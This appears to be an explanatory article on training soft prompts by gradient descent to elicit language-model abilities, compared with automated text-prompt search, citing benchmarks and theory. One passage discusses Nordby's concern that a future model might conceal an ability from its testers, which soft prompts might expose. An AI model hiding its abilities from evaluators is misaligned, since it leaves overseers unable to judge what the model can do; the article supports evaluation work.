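# Soft prompts trained by gradient descent as a way to measure what a language model can do, compared with searching for text prompts

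## What is a soft prompt, and why would an evaluator train one?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. People usually steer one with a written prompt, such as an instruction or a question, perhaps with a few worked examples. A soft prompt is a short sequence of vectors (lists of numbers) that steers the model from the place in its input where written words would otherwise go. Training sets these numbers and leaves the model itself unchanged. Researchers developed soft prompts in 2020 and 2021, some to find out what models had learned and others to adapt one large model to many tasks efficiently. Evaluators, whose job is to establish what a model can do, spend much of their time on elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability it has. A soft prompt sometimes does this where written prompts have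 failed.

### What a failed prompt leaves open

Suppose a model gets every chess problem in a test wrong. Either it cannot solve them or the prompt did not bring the ability out, and the score is the same in both cases. Solving fresh problems under any one prompt shows that the model has the ability, but failing under one prompt does not imply that it would fail under another. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (Nordby, 2025) starts from this asymmetry in what prompting by hand can show.

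Two reasonable prompts can produce very different scores. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) reports results for a Qwen3 model on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage from four options. When the model had to answer with the letter of an option and saw no worked example, it scored 25.87%, about what guessing would give. With one worked example, it scored 82.19%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the model scored 91% without examples in the letter format and 43% in a format that compares the probabilities of the answer texts. An evaluator who had run only the worse version of either test would have badly underrated the model and couldn't have known it from the score. *When Punctuation Matters*, which compares 8 models on 52 tasks, also describes high sensitivity to changes in phrasing and formatting that don't change the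 meaning.

The problem is worst for base models. A base model has been through pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text, but hasn't yet been trained to follow instructions. A post-trained model has had that further training, often with reinforcement learning (training by reward) as well. A base model continues whatever text it gets, as the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025) explains, so the evaluator must write a prompt that has the right answer as its natural continuation. Even a space at the end of the prompt can affect a base model's score, according to *InfiX-V1* (2026).

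Erkan, Boll and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation*, argue that benchmark scores reflect both whether a model has the knowledge and whether it can set out an answer in the required form. Erkan's blog post of the same title gives an example from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. One child picks up two dozen seashells, a second finds twice as many, and another takes a third of the second child's shells. The base model wrote 24, 48 and finally the correct answer, 16. It then repeated the question and gave the answer 8. The scoring rule counted only the number after four hash signs, so the model got no credit for its arithmetic.

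An evaluator can keep writing new prompts, but this is slow, and no number of failed prompts proves that the model can't do the task. In soft-prompt training, the evaluator instead computes which small change to the input would make the right answers more probable, makes that change, and repeats.

### What the model receives as input

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. It then looks up an embedding for each token, a vector that represents that token. This vector has 768 numbers in the small model BERT-base and 4,096 in many models with around 7 billion parameters. A text of *n* tokens becomes a table with *n* rows. The model's layers do arithmetic on these rows, one layer after another, to produce a probability for each possible next token. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers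 that determine this arithmetic. Pre-training sets them, and a frozen model is one whose weights stay the same during the procedure in question.

The model's arithmetic doesn't require a row to come from the vocabulary, so the rows of a soft prompt can hold any numbers, whereas a text prompt can only use the rows in the lookup table. *Learning How to Ask* (Qin and Eisner, 2021) gives an example of how this freedom might help. One could get the year of a person's death from a model by filling in the blanks of "___ performed until his death in ___". That wording suits the singer Cab Calloway but fits the painter Mary Cassatt badly, because she was a woman and did not perform. Shifting the vectors for "performed" and "his" a little could weaken the implied occupation and gender while keeping the rest of the meaning, though no English words would correspond exactly to the new vectors.

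However, people can't read a soft prompt the way they can read a text prompt. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) looked up the vocabulary words closest to each trained vector. They found tight clusters, such as "technology", "technologies" and "technological", and for one dataset with many science questions they often found words like "science" and "engineering". But the prompts made little sense when read as sequences of words.

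The loss measures the model's error during training. For soft prompts it is nearly always the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. At a probability of 0.02 the loss is about 3.9, and at 0.9 it is about 0.1. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number that training may change, and each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every number a small step against its slope, which lowers the loss if the step is small enough. Backpropagation is the standard algorithm for computing all the slopes in a single backward pass through the network.

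### The training procedure

The evaluator needs examples, each with an input *X* and a correct answer *Y*. The recipe below follows Lester and colleagues and uses the notation of Erkan's post. The soft prompt *S* is a table of *L* rows, each the same length as one of the model's embeddings, and *E(X)* is the embedded input.

1. Split the examples into a training set, a development set and a held-out test set. The test set takes no part in anything before the last step.
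2. Choose the length *L* and fill *S* with starting values.
3. Take a batch of training examples. For each one, look up *E(X)* and put *S* in front of it to form [S; E(X)]. If the input has *n* tokens, the combined table has *L* + *n* rows.
4. Run the frozen model on this table and compute the cross-entropy loss on the tokens of the correct answer.
5. Send the gradient back through all the layers to the input, and update *S* only.
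6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the score on the development set stops improving, or until a fixed number of steps has passed.
7. Put the finished *S* in front of the test inputs and score the answers.

Over *N* training examples, the procedure looks for the *S* that minimises

J(S) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | [S; E(xᵢ)])

where p is the probability that the frozen model assigns to the correct answer. If an answer has several tokens, its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens, each one given the tokens before it. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, write down the same objective for prompts that ask for facts. In its simplest form the update in step 5 is

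S ← S − η ∂J/∂S

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The model's weights enter into the calculation of p, and the backward pass has to run through them, but they receive no update. The same *S* goes in front of every input. It therefore cannot carry the answer to any one question, only something that helps across the whole set.

A third set of examples is needed because step 6 already uses the development set. Lester and colleagues stopped training when the score on the development set was best, then reported scores on that same set, which tends to inflate results a little. This matters less for comparing adaptation methods, which all get similar treatment, than for claims about what a model can do. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that when automated prompt tuning uses test items, the winning score may not match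 performance on fresh data. Qin and Eisner kept three sets apart. In a further experiment, they also made sure that no answer occurred in more than one set, so that a prompt could not score simply by favouring answers from the training set.

### Settings

The evaluator chooses the soft prompt's length, its starting values, the learning rate and when to stop training. Each of these choices can change the score.

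Lester and colleagues tried soft prompts of 1, 5, 20, 100 and 150 vectors. For most of their models, one vector was too few, and using more than 20 brought only marginal gains. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) used a related method and found that performance rose with length up to a threshold and then fell slightly. The threshold was 200 for summarising news articles and only 10 for describing the contents of a table. Beyond the threshold, loss on the training data kept falling while test performance got worse, which is the usual sign that training has begun to fit peculiarities of its own examples. Nordby has proposed using the number of vectors needed to bring out an ability as a measure of how accessible that ability is.

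A soft prompt can start from random numbers, which is the simplest choice, or from the embeddings of real tokens, such as common words, the names of the possible answers, or an existing prompt. Zhong and colleagues found that starting from a handwritten prompt gave consistently better results than starting at random, whereas Qin and Eisner found random starts nearly as good. The amount of data probably matters. When Li and Liang trained on only 50 to 500 examples, random starts led to low and highly variable performance. Starting from real words helped a good deal, even when the words were irrelevant to the task ("elephant", "divide"), though relevant words did slightly better. An evaluator with a few hundred examples would do well to start from words. With any amount of data, it is worth training from several starting points, because gradient descent only finds a minimum near where it begins.

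Published learning rates differ by a factor of up to 30,000. Lester and colleagues used 0.3, and Lester and Constant (2022), in *Guiding Frozen Language Models with Learned Soft Prompts*, call a rate of this size important for good results. Nordby used 0.001 throughout. *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* (2024) gives 0.0001 for Llama models with 8 billion parameters and 0.00001 for Mistral models. The optimisers and models differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they show that there is no safe default. Nordby warns that the right settings can vary with the task and the length of the prompt, and saw some training runs jump and regress. A soft prompt may therefore fail only because it was trained with poor settings, so the evaluator still has to search. But a handful of learning rates is much less to search through than the possible wordings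 of an English prompt.

When to stop training depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. Lester and colleagues wanted the best performance they could get, so they trained for up to 30,000 steps of 32 examples each, or 960,000 examples counting repeats. Erkan and colleagues chose to stop after 80 steps, or about 640 examples, to give the model enough training to learn the required answer format but, they argue, too little to learn anything new about the task. Nordby trained for between 512 and 4,096 steps, and on some tasks the loss was still falling at the end. Stopping early risks missing an ability that more training would have brought out, but longer training may teach the model something it could not do before.

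### The size of a soft prompt

Take the case of Erkan and colleagues, 10 vectors for a model with 7 billion parameters, and suppose that each vector has 4,096 numbers. Then

10 × 4,096 = 40,960 trainable numbers

40,960 ÷ 7,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00000585, or about 0.0006%

At two bytes per number, the soft prompt takes up about 82 kilobytes and the model 14 gigabytes. Lester and colleagues report a soft prompt of similar size for the largest version of T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters. It has five vectors of the same width, or 20,480 numbers in all.

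That small percentage alone does not show that a soft prompt can only bring out what the model had already learned. A soft prompt can hold far more information than a text prompt. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 carry about 150 bits, while 40,960 numbers of 16 bits each can hold about 655,000. This upper limit is a poor guide to how much information training actually stores in the prompt, so experiments are needed to find out whether training has used that capacity to teach the task.

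### Access, data and cost

To train a soft prompt, an evaluator must be able to put arbitrary vectors into the model's input and run the backward pass through its weights, which a service that only returns text does not allow. Nordby therefore expects the method to be most useful inside the laboratories that build models and to outside evaluators with their permission, and counts the restriction as an advantage because attackers face it too. This advantage applies only when developers keep the weights private, since anyone can train a soft prompt for a downloadable model. *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs* (2025) notes that soft prompts have become more common in the interfaces through which companies sell access to models. A provider could in principle run the training for an evaluator. The paper also notes that a soft prompt is closely tied to the model it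 was made for. Comparing seven models therefore takes at least seven soft prompts for each task.

Training a soft prompt also requires examples with known answers. For each type of fact, Zhong and colleagues used 800 examples for training and 200 for development. Such examples are easy to find for arithmetic or general knowledge, but harder to find for the abilities that worry safety evaluators most. There may be few or no agreed answers, or the answers may be things nobody should write down. An evaluator would then have to train on a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one, and the result would depend on how close the resemblance is.

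Computation is usually the smaller obstacle, though estimates vary. Erkan estimates that the 80 steps take about a minute and a half for a 7-billion-parameter model. The group fairness study trained 50 vectors on 1,000 examples for 20 passes through the data, and needed about 120 GPU-hours per model and dataset on older hardware. Nordby used a single consumer GPU and models of at most 1.1 billion parameters, and says limited computing power was the main difficulty. On most of Nordby's tasks, training ended before the loss leveled off.

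### Two relatives

Prefix tuning (Li and Liang) also freezes the model but trains vectors at every layer, not only at the input. Fine-tuning changes either all the weights or a small added set.

Someone who only wants a model to perform well can choose among these methods by the resources they require, but an evaluator uses them to answer different questions. Nordby argues that methods which alter the model's internal workings may introduce abilities the original did not have, and so are less suited to finding out what inputs alone could bring out. A soft prompt changes only the model's input, not the function it computes. The argument is sound, but no user can type a soft prompt, so training one shows what some input vectors could bring out, which may be more than any text could.

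### From factual probes to safety evaluations

Researchers were using prompts to measure language models before soft prompts existed. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) tested models on fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "Dante was born in ___", and counted a fact as known if the model ranked the right word first. They wrote one template for each type of fact in their main collections. For some types, they noticed that other wordings gave better or worse results, and they concluded that their scores were a lower bound, meaning that the true values are at least that high. The wording may explain some of the misses. For "Hamburg Airport is named after ___", the largest version of BERT ranked Hess, Hermann and Schmidt ahead of Hamburg, perhaps because the phrase "named after" led it towards people's names.

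If handwritten templates give a lower bound, better prompts should raise it. Zhong and colleagues recount that other researchers first collected alternative wordings, then had a program search for good sequences of tokens. In a paper submitted in November 2020, Qin and Eisner dropped the restriction to real tokens and trained the prompt's vectors directly. They compared prompting a language model to opinion polling and to questioning young children, who can be very sensitive to how a question is phrased. They observed that with a language model, unlike a child, gradient descent can tune the question. In 2021, Zhong and colleagues did much the same with OptiPrompt. It recovered more facts than the earlier searches, but they also asked whether prompts trained on facts might be learning from those facts.

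Li and Liang used continuous prompts for a different reason: they wanted to avoid storing a full copy of a large model for every task. They trained vectors because searching over words is computationally hard. Lester and colleagues simplified the method by keeping only the vectors at the input, and found that its performance caught up with fine-tuning as models grew. Most later work uses this simpler form. For a time, soft prompts were better known for adapting models than for measuring them, but later work returned to measurement. *Soft-prompt Tuning for Large Language Models to Evaluate Bias* (2023) used them to look for social bias in models, partly because training the prompt keeps the evaluator's own leanings out of the wording.

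Nordby's proposal extends this to safety evaluations and adds a new argument. A future model might conceal an ability from the people testing it. Nordby reasons that this would be hard to do against a soft prompt because gradient descent built the model, so the model's machinery must also be open to gradient descent on the input. The argument has some merit, but the paper's experiments could not test it because none of the small models showed any sign of concealment. Gradient descent can also miss a good prompt that exists. In the forum post *soft prompts for evaluation measuring conditional distance*, Nordby more cautiously says that a failure with soft prompts is not a hard guarantee that the ability is out of reach.

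Erkan and colleagues use soft prompts for a more everyday purpose, to help a laboratory choose between ways of pre-training. Such a laboratory ends up with many candidate base models, and post-training them all to find the best would be impractical. They instead train a soft prompt of ten vectors for 80 steps on each model and benchmark, which is meant to rank the models fairly enough to choose between them.

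## How does a search over text prompts work, and why is it harder?

Text prompts are harder to search over because tokens are discrete, so a prompt can't be changed in the small steps that soft-prompt training uses. A search can replace the token "film" with "movie" or "seven", but it can't move "film" a hundredth of the way toward either. Backpropagation still gives a gradient for the embedding at each position, but a step along it almost always ends at a point that matches no token. *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering* (2025) describes two ways around this: using gradients as an approximate guide for choosing tokens, or training vectors instead.

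Trying every prompt is out of the question. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of five-token prompts is

50,000⁵ ≈ 3 × 10²³

and a computer that tested a million of them per second would need about ten billion years. Discrete prompt search, meaning any automated search for a good text prompt, therefore tests only a minute fraction of the possibilities. The methods differ in how they pick that fraction.

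### Ranking tokens by the gradient

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, used the gradient to decide which tokens were worth trying. Their models, BERT and RoBERTa, fill in a blank in a text. To classify a film review, they gave the model the review, then a few "trigger" tokens that were the same for every review, then a blank. They added up the probabilities of words linked to praise and of words linked to criticism, and the larger sum decided the answer. The search for trigger tokens goes like this:

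1. Fill the trigger positions with placeholders.
2. Run the model on a batch of training examples and compute the gradient at one trigger position.
3. Use it to estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, how much that token would help in that position. Keep the *k* most promising.
4. Try each of the *k* tokens on a second batch and keep the one that gives the correct answers the highest probability.
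5. Repeat, and at the end return the prompt that did best on the development set.

The estimate in step 3 is a first-order approximation. Let e_old be the embedding of the current token, e_w the embedding of a candidate *w*, and g the gradient of the log-probability of the correct answer with respect to the embedding at that position. Swapping the tokens changes the loss by about

ΔL ≈ −(e_w − e_old) · g

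The term e_old · g is the same for every token, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The candidates are the *k* tokens with the largest values of e_w · g. Scoring the whole vocabulary this way takes about as much compute as one forward and one backward pass.

The approximation is linear, so it is reliable only near the current embedding. Another token's embedding is usually not that close, so step 4 has to run the model on each candidate. This takes *k* more forward passes, and Shin and colleagues tried *k* from 10 to 100. If a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, a step with 100 candidates takes roughly as much as 103 forward passes. A soft-prompt step on the same batch takes about as much as 3, and it adjusts every number in the prompt, while the AutoPrompt step changes one token.

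The search is also greedy. It changes one token at a time and keeps the best immediate result, so it easily misses two changes that help only together. Shin and colleagues say this sometimes makes it brittle. Still, it can find prompts that nobody would write. The best one for RoBERTa on film reviews was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", which scored 91.4%, against 85.2% for a handwritten prompt. On two other datasets, one about paraphrase and one about whether one sentence follows from another, neither handwritten nor AutoPrompt prompts did much better than chance. Shin and colleagues declined to conclude from this that BERT lacked the knowledge.

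### Having a language model rewrite the prompt

Black-box methods use only the model's outputs, not its gradients. In many recent methods, a language model reads the current prompt and examples of its failures, then proposes a new version. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of this kind that can improve several prompts in a larger system, and the idea is the same for a single prompt.

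GEPA divides the training data into one set for learning and one for selection, and scores a simple starting prompt on the selection set. In each round, it picks a prompt from its pool and runs it on a small batch from the learning set. It collects the model's reasoning and answers, the scores, and any written feedback, such as compiler errors. A language model uses these to write a revised prompt. If the revision scores higher on the same batch, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on the selection set. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the selection set.

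A search that always revises the current best prompt tends to get stuck on variations of one idea. GEPA instead finds the prompts that have the top score on at least one selection example, and discards any that another prompt matches or beats on every example. It then picks at random among the rest, favouring prompts with the top score on more examples. On four tests with the model Qwen3 8B, this rule raised the average gain from 6 points to 12.

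In one experiment, the model had to write a second search query after reading the results of a first. The starting prompt was a single sentence that named the inputs and the output. The final prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini had several sections of advice, including a warning not to rephrase the original question. Another piece of advice was that if the first document gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the query should ask about the region.

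This kind of search is manageable because the rewriting model generates only coherent prompts, but that also makes it unlikely to find anything like AutoPrompt's string of odd words. The results also depend on how good the rewriting model is. Hazman, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation*, point out that most such methods use very large models, and that one of them, PromptWizard, worked reliably with GPT-4 but made results significantly worse with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Their own method, which relies less on the rewriting model, evolves sequences of small edits, such as swapping two phrases, deleting a sentence or replacing a word with a synonym.

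Searching for text prompts can still improve a small model's scores. Qwen3 8B also has about 8 billion parameters, and GEPA improved on its starting prompts in all six tests. MIPROv2, an older optimiser, left the same model below its starting score on three of the six. An evaluator should therefore always include the starting prompt in the comparison.

### Training vectors and rounding them to tokens

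Another way to get a text prompt is to train a soft prompt and then replace each vector with the nearest token, but the result may not work as well as the soft prompt. Infinitely many vectors round to the same token, and the model can respond quite differently to two of them.

*Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) showed that a soft prompt can work well on a task even when its nearest tokens form an irrelevant text. The researchers trained soft prompts for GPT-2 on five classification tasks, with an extra term in the loss that pulled the vectors towards a chosen text. They used 62 irrelevant texts, which were either instructions for other tasks or random sentences. In most cases the tokens nearest to the trained vectors reproduced the chosen text nearly exactly, yet accuracy was on average only 0.6% to 2.3% lower than for soft prompts trained without the extra term. One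 soft prompt sorted news articles by topic with 89.2% accuracy while its nearest tokens formed an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Pulling the vectors towards a correct description of the task worked no better than pulling them towards an irrelevant text.

This proves that the nearest text need not describe what a soft prompt does. It doesn't show what happens to ordinary soft prompts, because the training forced these vectors towards unrelated text. For those, *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) reports that rounding loses the entire gain in performance, but *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) found a partial recovery in models that handle both images and text. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) proposes training a separate model to translate soft prompts into language, and notes that no reliable such translator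 existed before.

Rounding does less damage if it happens during training. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) keeps a set of unrounded vectors. At every step, it rounds a copy to the nearest tokens, runs the model on the copy and computes the gradient there, but applies the update to the unrounded vectors. Small updates can then accumulate until a vector crosses into another token's region. Rounding the vectors themselves after every step would erase those updates. On film reviews, GPT-2 Large scored 81% with only a fixed template, 88% with the best text prompts from this method and 93% with a soft prompt. The text prompts achieved a little over half of the soft prompt's gain.

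A shortfall like this can occur because no better text prompt exists or because the search missed one. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes a search for 20 tokens that would make a model answer in German when added to the end of a prompt. Replacing the tokens with trained vectors raised the success rate to 97% for one small model and 93% for another, and the paper concludes that the search over tokens is a limitation. But trained vectors are both easier to search for and less restricted than tokens, so the improvement doesn't show whether the search missed a better set of tokens.

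### How hard the search is in theory

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that deciding whether a good enough text prompt exists is NP-complete. Their result applies to a transformer (the type of network behind nearly all current language models) with fixed weights and a finite set of questions with answers. The prompt must reach a target loss, and its length may be at most some fixed polynomial in the length of the answers. A proposed prompt is quick to check, but a fast method that always determined whether one exists would also give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, so the difficulty is probably not just a weakness of current search methods.

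The proof starts from 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. For any such formula, Yu and colleagues construct a transformer and a task for which a good enough prompt exists exactly when the formula can be satisfied. The result holds even for a task with a single question. Finding the prompt with the lowest loss is at least as hard as deciding whether a good enough prompt exists.

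This is a worst-case result about transformers built to be difficult. It does not imply that a good prompt for a particular trained model is hard to find, and AutoPrompt and GEPA often find useful ones. If the common belief is right, no fast search can work for every model and task and always tell when no good prompt exists. An evaluator whose search fails therefore has no general guarantee that there was nothing to find. The theorem also doesn't show that soft prompts are easy to optimise. Khashabi and colleagues note that the loss for soft prompts has many local minima. Having a usable gradient at every step helps in practice, but it hasn't been proven to lead to a good prompt.

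Yu and colleagues also proved limits on what text prompts of different lengths can do. When a prompt is much shorter than the answer, its influence fades as the answer goes on, so for any given transformer and a long enough answer, it hardly changes the average loss per token. There are also far fewer short prompts than long answers, so for some answers no short prompt can work. Very long prompts leave the question with little influence on the answer. If such a prompt gets the model to give a certain answer to one question, the model will give that answer with almost the same probability to any other question of the same length that ends in the same token, provided the answer is longer than the question. Prompts whose length is proportional to the answer's can avoid both problems, at least for some transformers.

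These limits describe what happens as the lengths grow, but they don't specify the lengths at which a real model would be affected. Many tests require only a letter or a number as an answer, so the limit on short prompts has little bearing on them. Yu and colleagues contrast their results with earlier proofs that soft prompts can make a transformer memorise any finite dataset. They note that those proofs allow changes to the embedding layer, so the settings differ.

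A further theorem gives the number of examples that guarantees a prompt will do about as well on new questions as on the ones used to find it. For a prompt of length *L*, a vocabulary of *T* tokens, a permitted gap ε and a failure probability δ, it is enough to have

N ≥ (√(8L ln(T + 1)) + √(½ ln(1/δ)))² / ε²

For five tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000, a gap of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, the bound requires about 48,500 examples. Shin and colleagues had at most 1,000 for each type of fact. The bound requires so many because it covers every possible prompt of that length at once. Testing only the prompt that the search chose, on held-out data, takes far fewer examples.

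### Access, readability, transfer and cost

| | Soft prompt | AutoPrompt | Rewriting, as in GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for the search | Weights and gradients | Weights and gradients | Outputs and a way to score them |
| Needed to use the result | An interface that accepts vectors | Any text interface | Any text interface |
| Readable | No | As words, but rarely as sentences | Yes |
| Usable on another model | Not directly | Yes | Yes |

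The clearest advantage of black-box search is that it doesn't need access to the model's weights. Agrawal and colleagues could optimise prompts for GPT-4.1 Mini, whose weights are private. Their method also needs only a score for each answer, whereas the usual soft-prompt training needs the text of a correct answer. For some tasks, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests, an evaluator can check an answer without having a correct one to train on.

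Readable prompts are easier to inspect. Shin and colleagues barred their fact-finding prompts from containing proper nouns or any answer from the training data, so that the search couldn't put common answers in the prompt. No such filter exists for a soft prompt. But text prompts aren't always readable. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) finds that machine-optimised prompts consist largely of nouns and usually include nonsensical fragments of words. Even when a prompt is fluent, it may be unclear why it works. *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* looked for instructions that would make a model select men and women at equal rates. The lower rate was 99.5% of the higher one when the instruction called sex a "neutral feature", but 82% when a similar instruction called it a "protected feature".

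Text prompts found on one model can also work on another. Prompts that GEPA found using only Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9 points, compared with 12 for prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. An evaluator without access to a model's weights could therefore search on an open model and try the results on the closed one. Since prompts optimised on the model itself did better, a poor score with a prompt from another model would be weak evidence that the model lacks an ability.

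Neither approach always takes less compute. The fairness study needed about 35 GPU-hours per model and dataset to optimise a text prompt over 100 rounds of rewriting, compared with 120 or so for a soft prompt. The soft prompts also gave a worse balance between fairness and accuracy, possibly because of their settings or because the study trained them on the model's own predictions instead of true labels. But AutoPrompt's search over settings for film reviews took two days on eight GPUs, or 384 GPU-hours, for models with at most 355 million parameters. Erkan's estimate for 80 steps of soft-prompt training is far lower, at a minute and a half. The hardware, models and tasks all differ, but much of the spread comes from how long each group chose to search.

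## Does a soft prompt reach further than the best text prompt?

In principle, a soft prompt can do whatever a text prompt of the same length can do, because a text prompt is a special case of a soft prompt. Trained soft prompts have usually scored higher than the best text prompts researchers could find, though often by only a few points and not on every task.

### The argument from inclusion

The embedding of every token is a point in the space that soft-prompt training searches, so every text prompt is also a possible soft prompt. With J for the loss on the training examples, it follows that

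lowest J over all soft prompts of length *L* ≤ lowest J over all text prompts of length *L*

because widening a search can't raise the minimum. The 3 × 10²³ text prompts of five tokens are separate points in a space of 20,480 dimensions, if each embedding has 4,096 numbers. A soft prompt can be any of those points or anything in between.

The argument holds only if both prompts have the same length and position in the input. A soft prompt of five vectors may do worse than a page of instructions, and a soft prompt placed before a question may do worse than text placed after it.

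This argument also doesn't guarantee a better test score, for two reasons. First, it shows that a good soft prompt exists, but gradient descent may not find it. An evaluator can guard against this by starting from the best known text prompt and keeping a new version only if its training loss is lower. Second, a prompt that fits the training examples better may do worse on new ones. Starting from a good text prompt doesn't prevent this, because training can still change it into one that suits only the training examples.

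### Recovering facts from BERT

Zhong and colleagues compared soft prompts with text prompts in their work on OptiPrompt. They tested BERT-base on 41 types of fact, or relations, such as a person's place of birth. The test set had 34,039 facts, up to 1,000 per relation, and none of them were among the 800 training and 200 development facts for each relation. The model received the subject's name, the trained vectors and a blank, in that order. An answer counted as correct only if the right word ranked first, as in the original tests by Petroni and colleagues.

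AutoPrompt's text prompts used the same training data and the same layout, with five tokens in place of the vectors. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over relations. The harder split leaves out questions in which the subject's name makes the answer easy to guess.

| Prompt | All facts | Harder split | One-to-one relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 31.1 | 21.8 | 68.0 |
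| Handwritten plus paraphrases | 34.1 | 28.7 | 65.0 |
| AutoPrompt, 5 tokens | 42.2 | 31.3 | 58.0 |
| Soft prompt, 5 vectors, random start | 47.6 | 37.5 | 49.6 |
| Soft prompt, 10 vectors, random start | 48.1 | 37.9 | 60.7 |
| Soft prompt, handwritten start | 48.6 | 38.4 | 59.6 |

The best soft prompts beat AutoPrompt by 6.4 points on all facts and by 7.1 on the harder split. In the fairest comparison, soft prompts with five vectors scored 5.4 points higher than AutoPrompt with five tokens. Doubling the number of vectors added only half a point.

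AutoPrompt may have missed a better set of five tokens, so the 5.4-point gain may partly reflect how much easier vectors are to optimise, in addition to any real advantage they have over text. Some of the gain may also come from patterns in the training facts, a possibility Zhong and colleagues investigated with random controls.

The exception is the one-to-one group, which contains only two relations, a country's capital and the reverse. Here the handwritten prompts scored 68.0% and the soft prompts between 49.6% and 60.7%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that very few prompts work well for these relations and that gradient descent has trouble finding them. That could explain the results from random starts, but it doesn't fully explain the last row of the table, where training began from the handwritten prompts and ended at 59.6%. The vectors probably changed because the new ones fitted the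 training facts better. Two relations are not much evidence, but they are another reason to score the starting prompt too.

### Coin flips

For a real language model, nobody knows how good the best text prompt is, because there are too many prompts to try. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using a vocabulary of two tokens, heads and tails.

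They trained small networks to predict sequences of 100 coin flips. One network was a transformer with a single attention layer, and the other was an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time. Each training sequence came from a new coin, and every probability of heads between 0 and 1 was equally likely. A network therefore had to infer the coin's bias from the flips it had seen. The best possible prediction in this situation follows Laplace's rule. After *n* flips with *k* heads,

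probability that the next flip is heads = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

The researchers then looked for a prompt that would make the network predict the flips of a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. There are only 2⁶ = 64 text prompts of six flips, so they tried them all. They also trained soft prompts of six vectors, each with 128 numbers, on 256,000 sequences of 50 flips from that coin.

With the soft prompt, both networks predicted about as well as a predictor that knows the coin's bias. None of the 64 text prompts achieved this. The soft prompts were trained on sequences of 50 flips, and the networks' predictions were only slightly worse on sequences of 200.

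Six flips are too few for an ideal predictor to settle on 20%. Under Laplace's rule, it gives heads a probability of 2/8, or 25%, after one head in six flips, and 1/8, or 12.5%, after none. Six flips are also weak evidence, so the prediction keeps moving. If the prompt contains one head and the next flip is also heads, the prediction rises to 3/9, or 33%, though the coin hasn't changed.

A longer text prompt would do much better. After 19 heads in 98 flips, the predicted probability of heads is 20/100, or 20%, and another head raises it only to 21/101, or 20.8%. Genewein and colleagues argue more generally that if the target is a single task that the training covered, a long enough text prompt brings an ideal predictor arbitrarily close to optimal. For this coin, then, the soft prompt's theoretical advantage is that it needs only six positions, while text would need many more to do the same.

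The soft prompt does this by putting the network into internal states that no sequence of six real flips can produce. Genewein and colleagues projected the activations of the trained networks onto two dimensions, one tracking how many flips the network had seen and the other the ratio of heads to tails. The trained vectors, which are unlike any input from pre-training, moved the network to states outside its usual range, but it still handled the following flips normally.

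Two intermediate methods help explain the soft prompt's advantage. One filled each position with a blend of the heads and tails token embeddings, and the other allowed any weighted combination of them, including negative weights. Neither reached optimal prediction. Every combination of two embeddings lies in a plane, while the soft prompt could use all 128 dimensions.

A real language model has tens of thousands of tokens and only a few thousand dimensions, so combinations of its token embeddings can probably reach any direction. A text prompt is still restricted, because it must put exactly one token in each position. Genewein and colleagues point out that real language models differ in this way from the networks they tested. They expect soft prompts to beat optimised text on the largest models too, given enough training data, but they are extrapolating from networks that predict coin flips.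 Soft prompts could also steer an untrained transformer quite well, so a prompt that reaches further doesn't necessarily show more of what the model had learned.

### Can words do the same job?

If a long text can match six vectors on coin flips, perhaps some text can match a soft prompt on a language task. One way to look for such a text is to translate the soft prompt into words.

Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, had the model itself describe the soft prompt. Their method, InSPEcT, works like this:

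1. Run the model on the soft prompt and copy the internal vectors at one layer.
2. Write a second prompt that describes a few unrelated tasks and ends in a row of placeholder letters.
3. Run the model on the second prompt, but replace its internal vectors at the placeholders with the copied ones.
4. Let the model continue the text.

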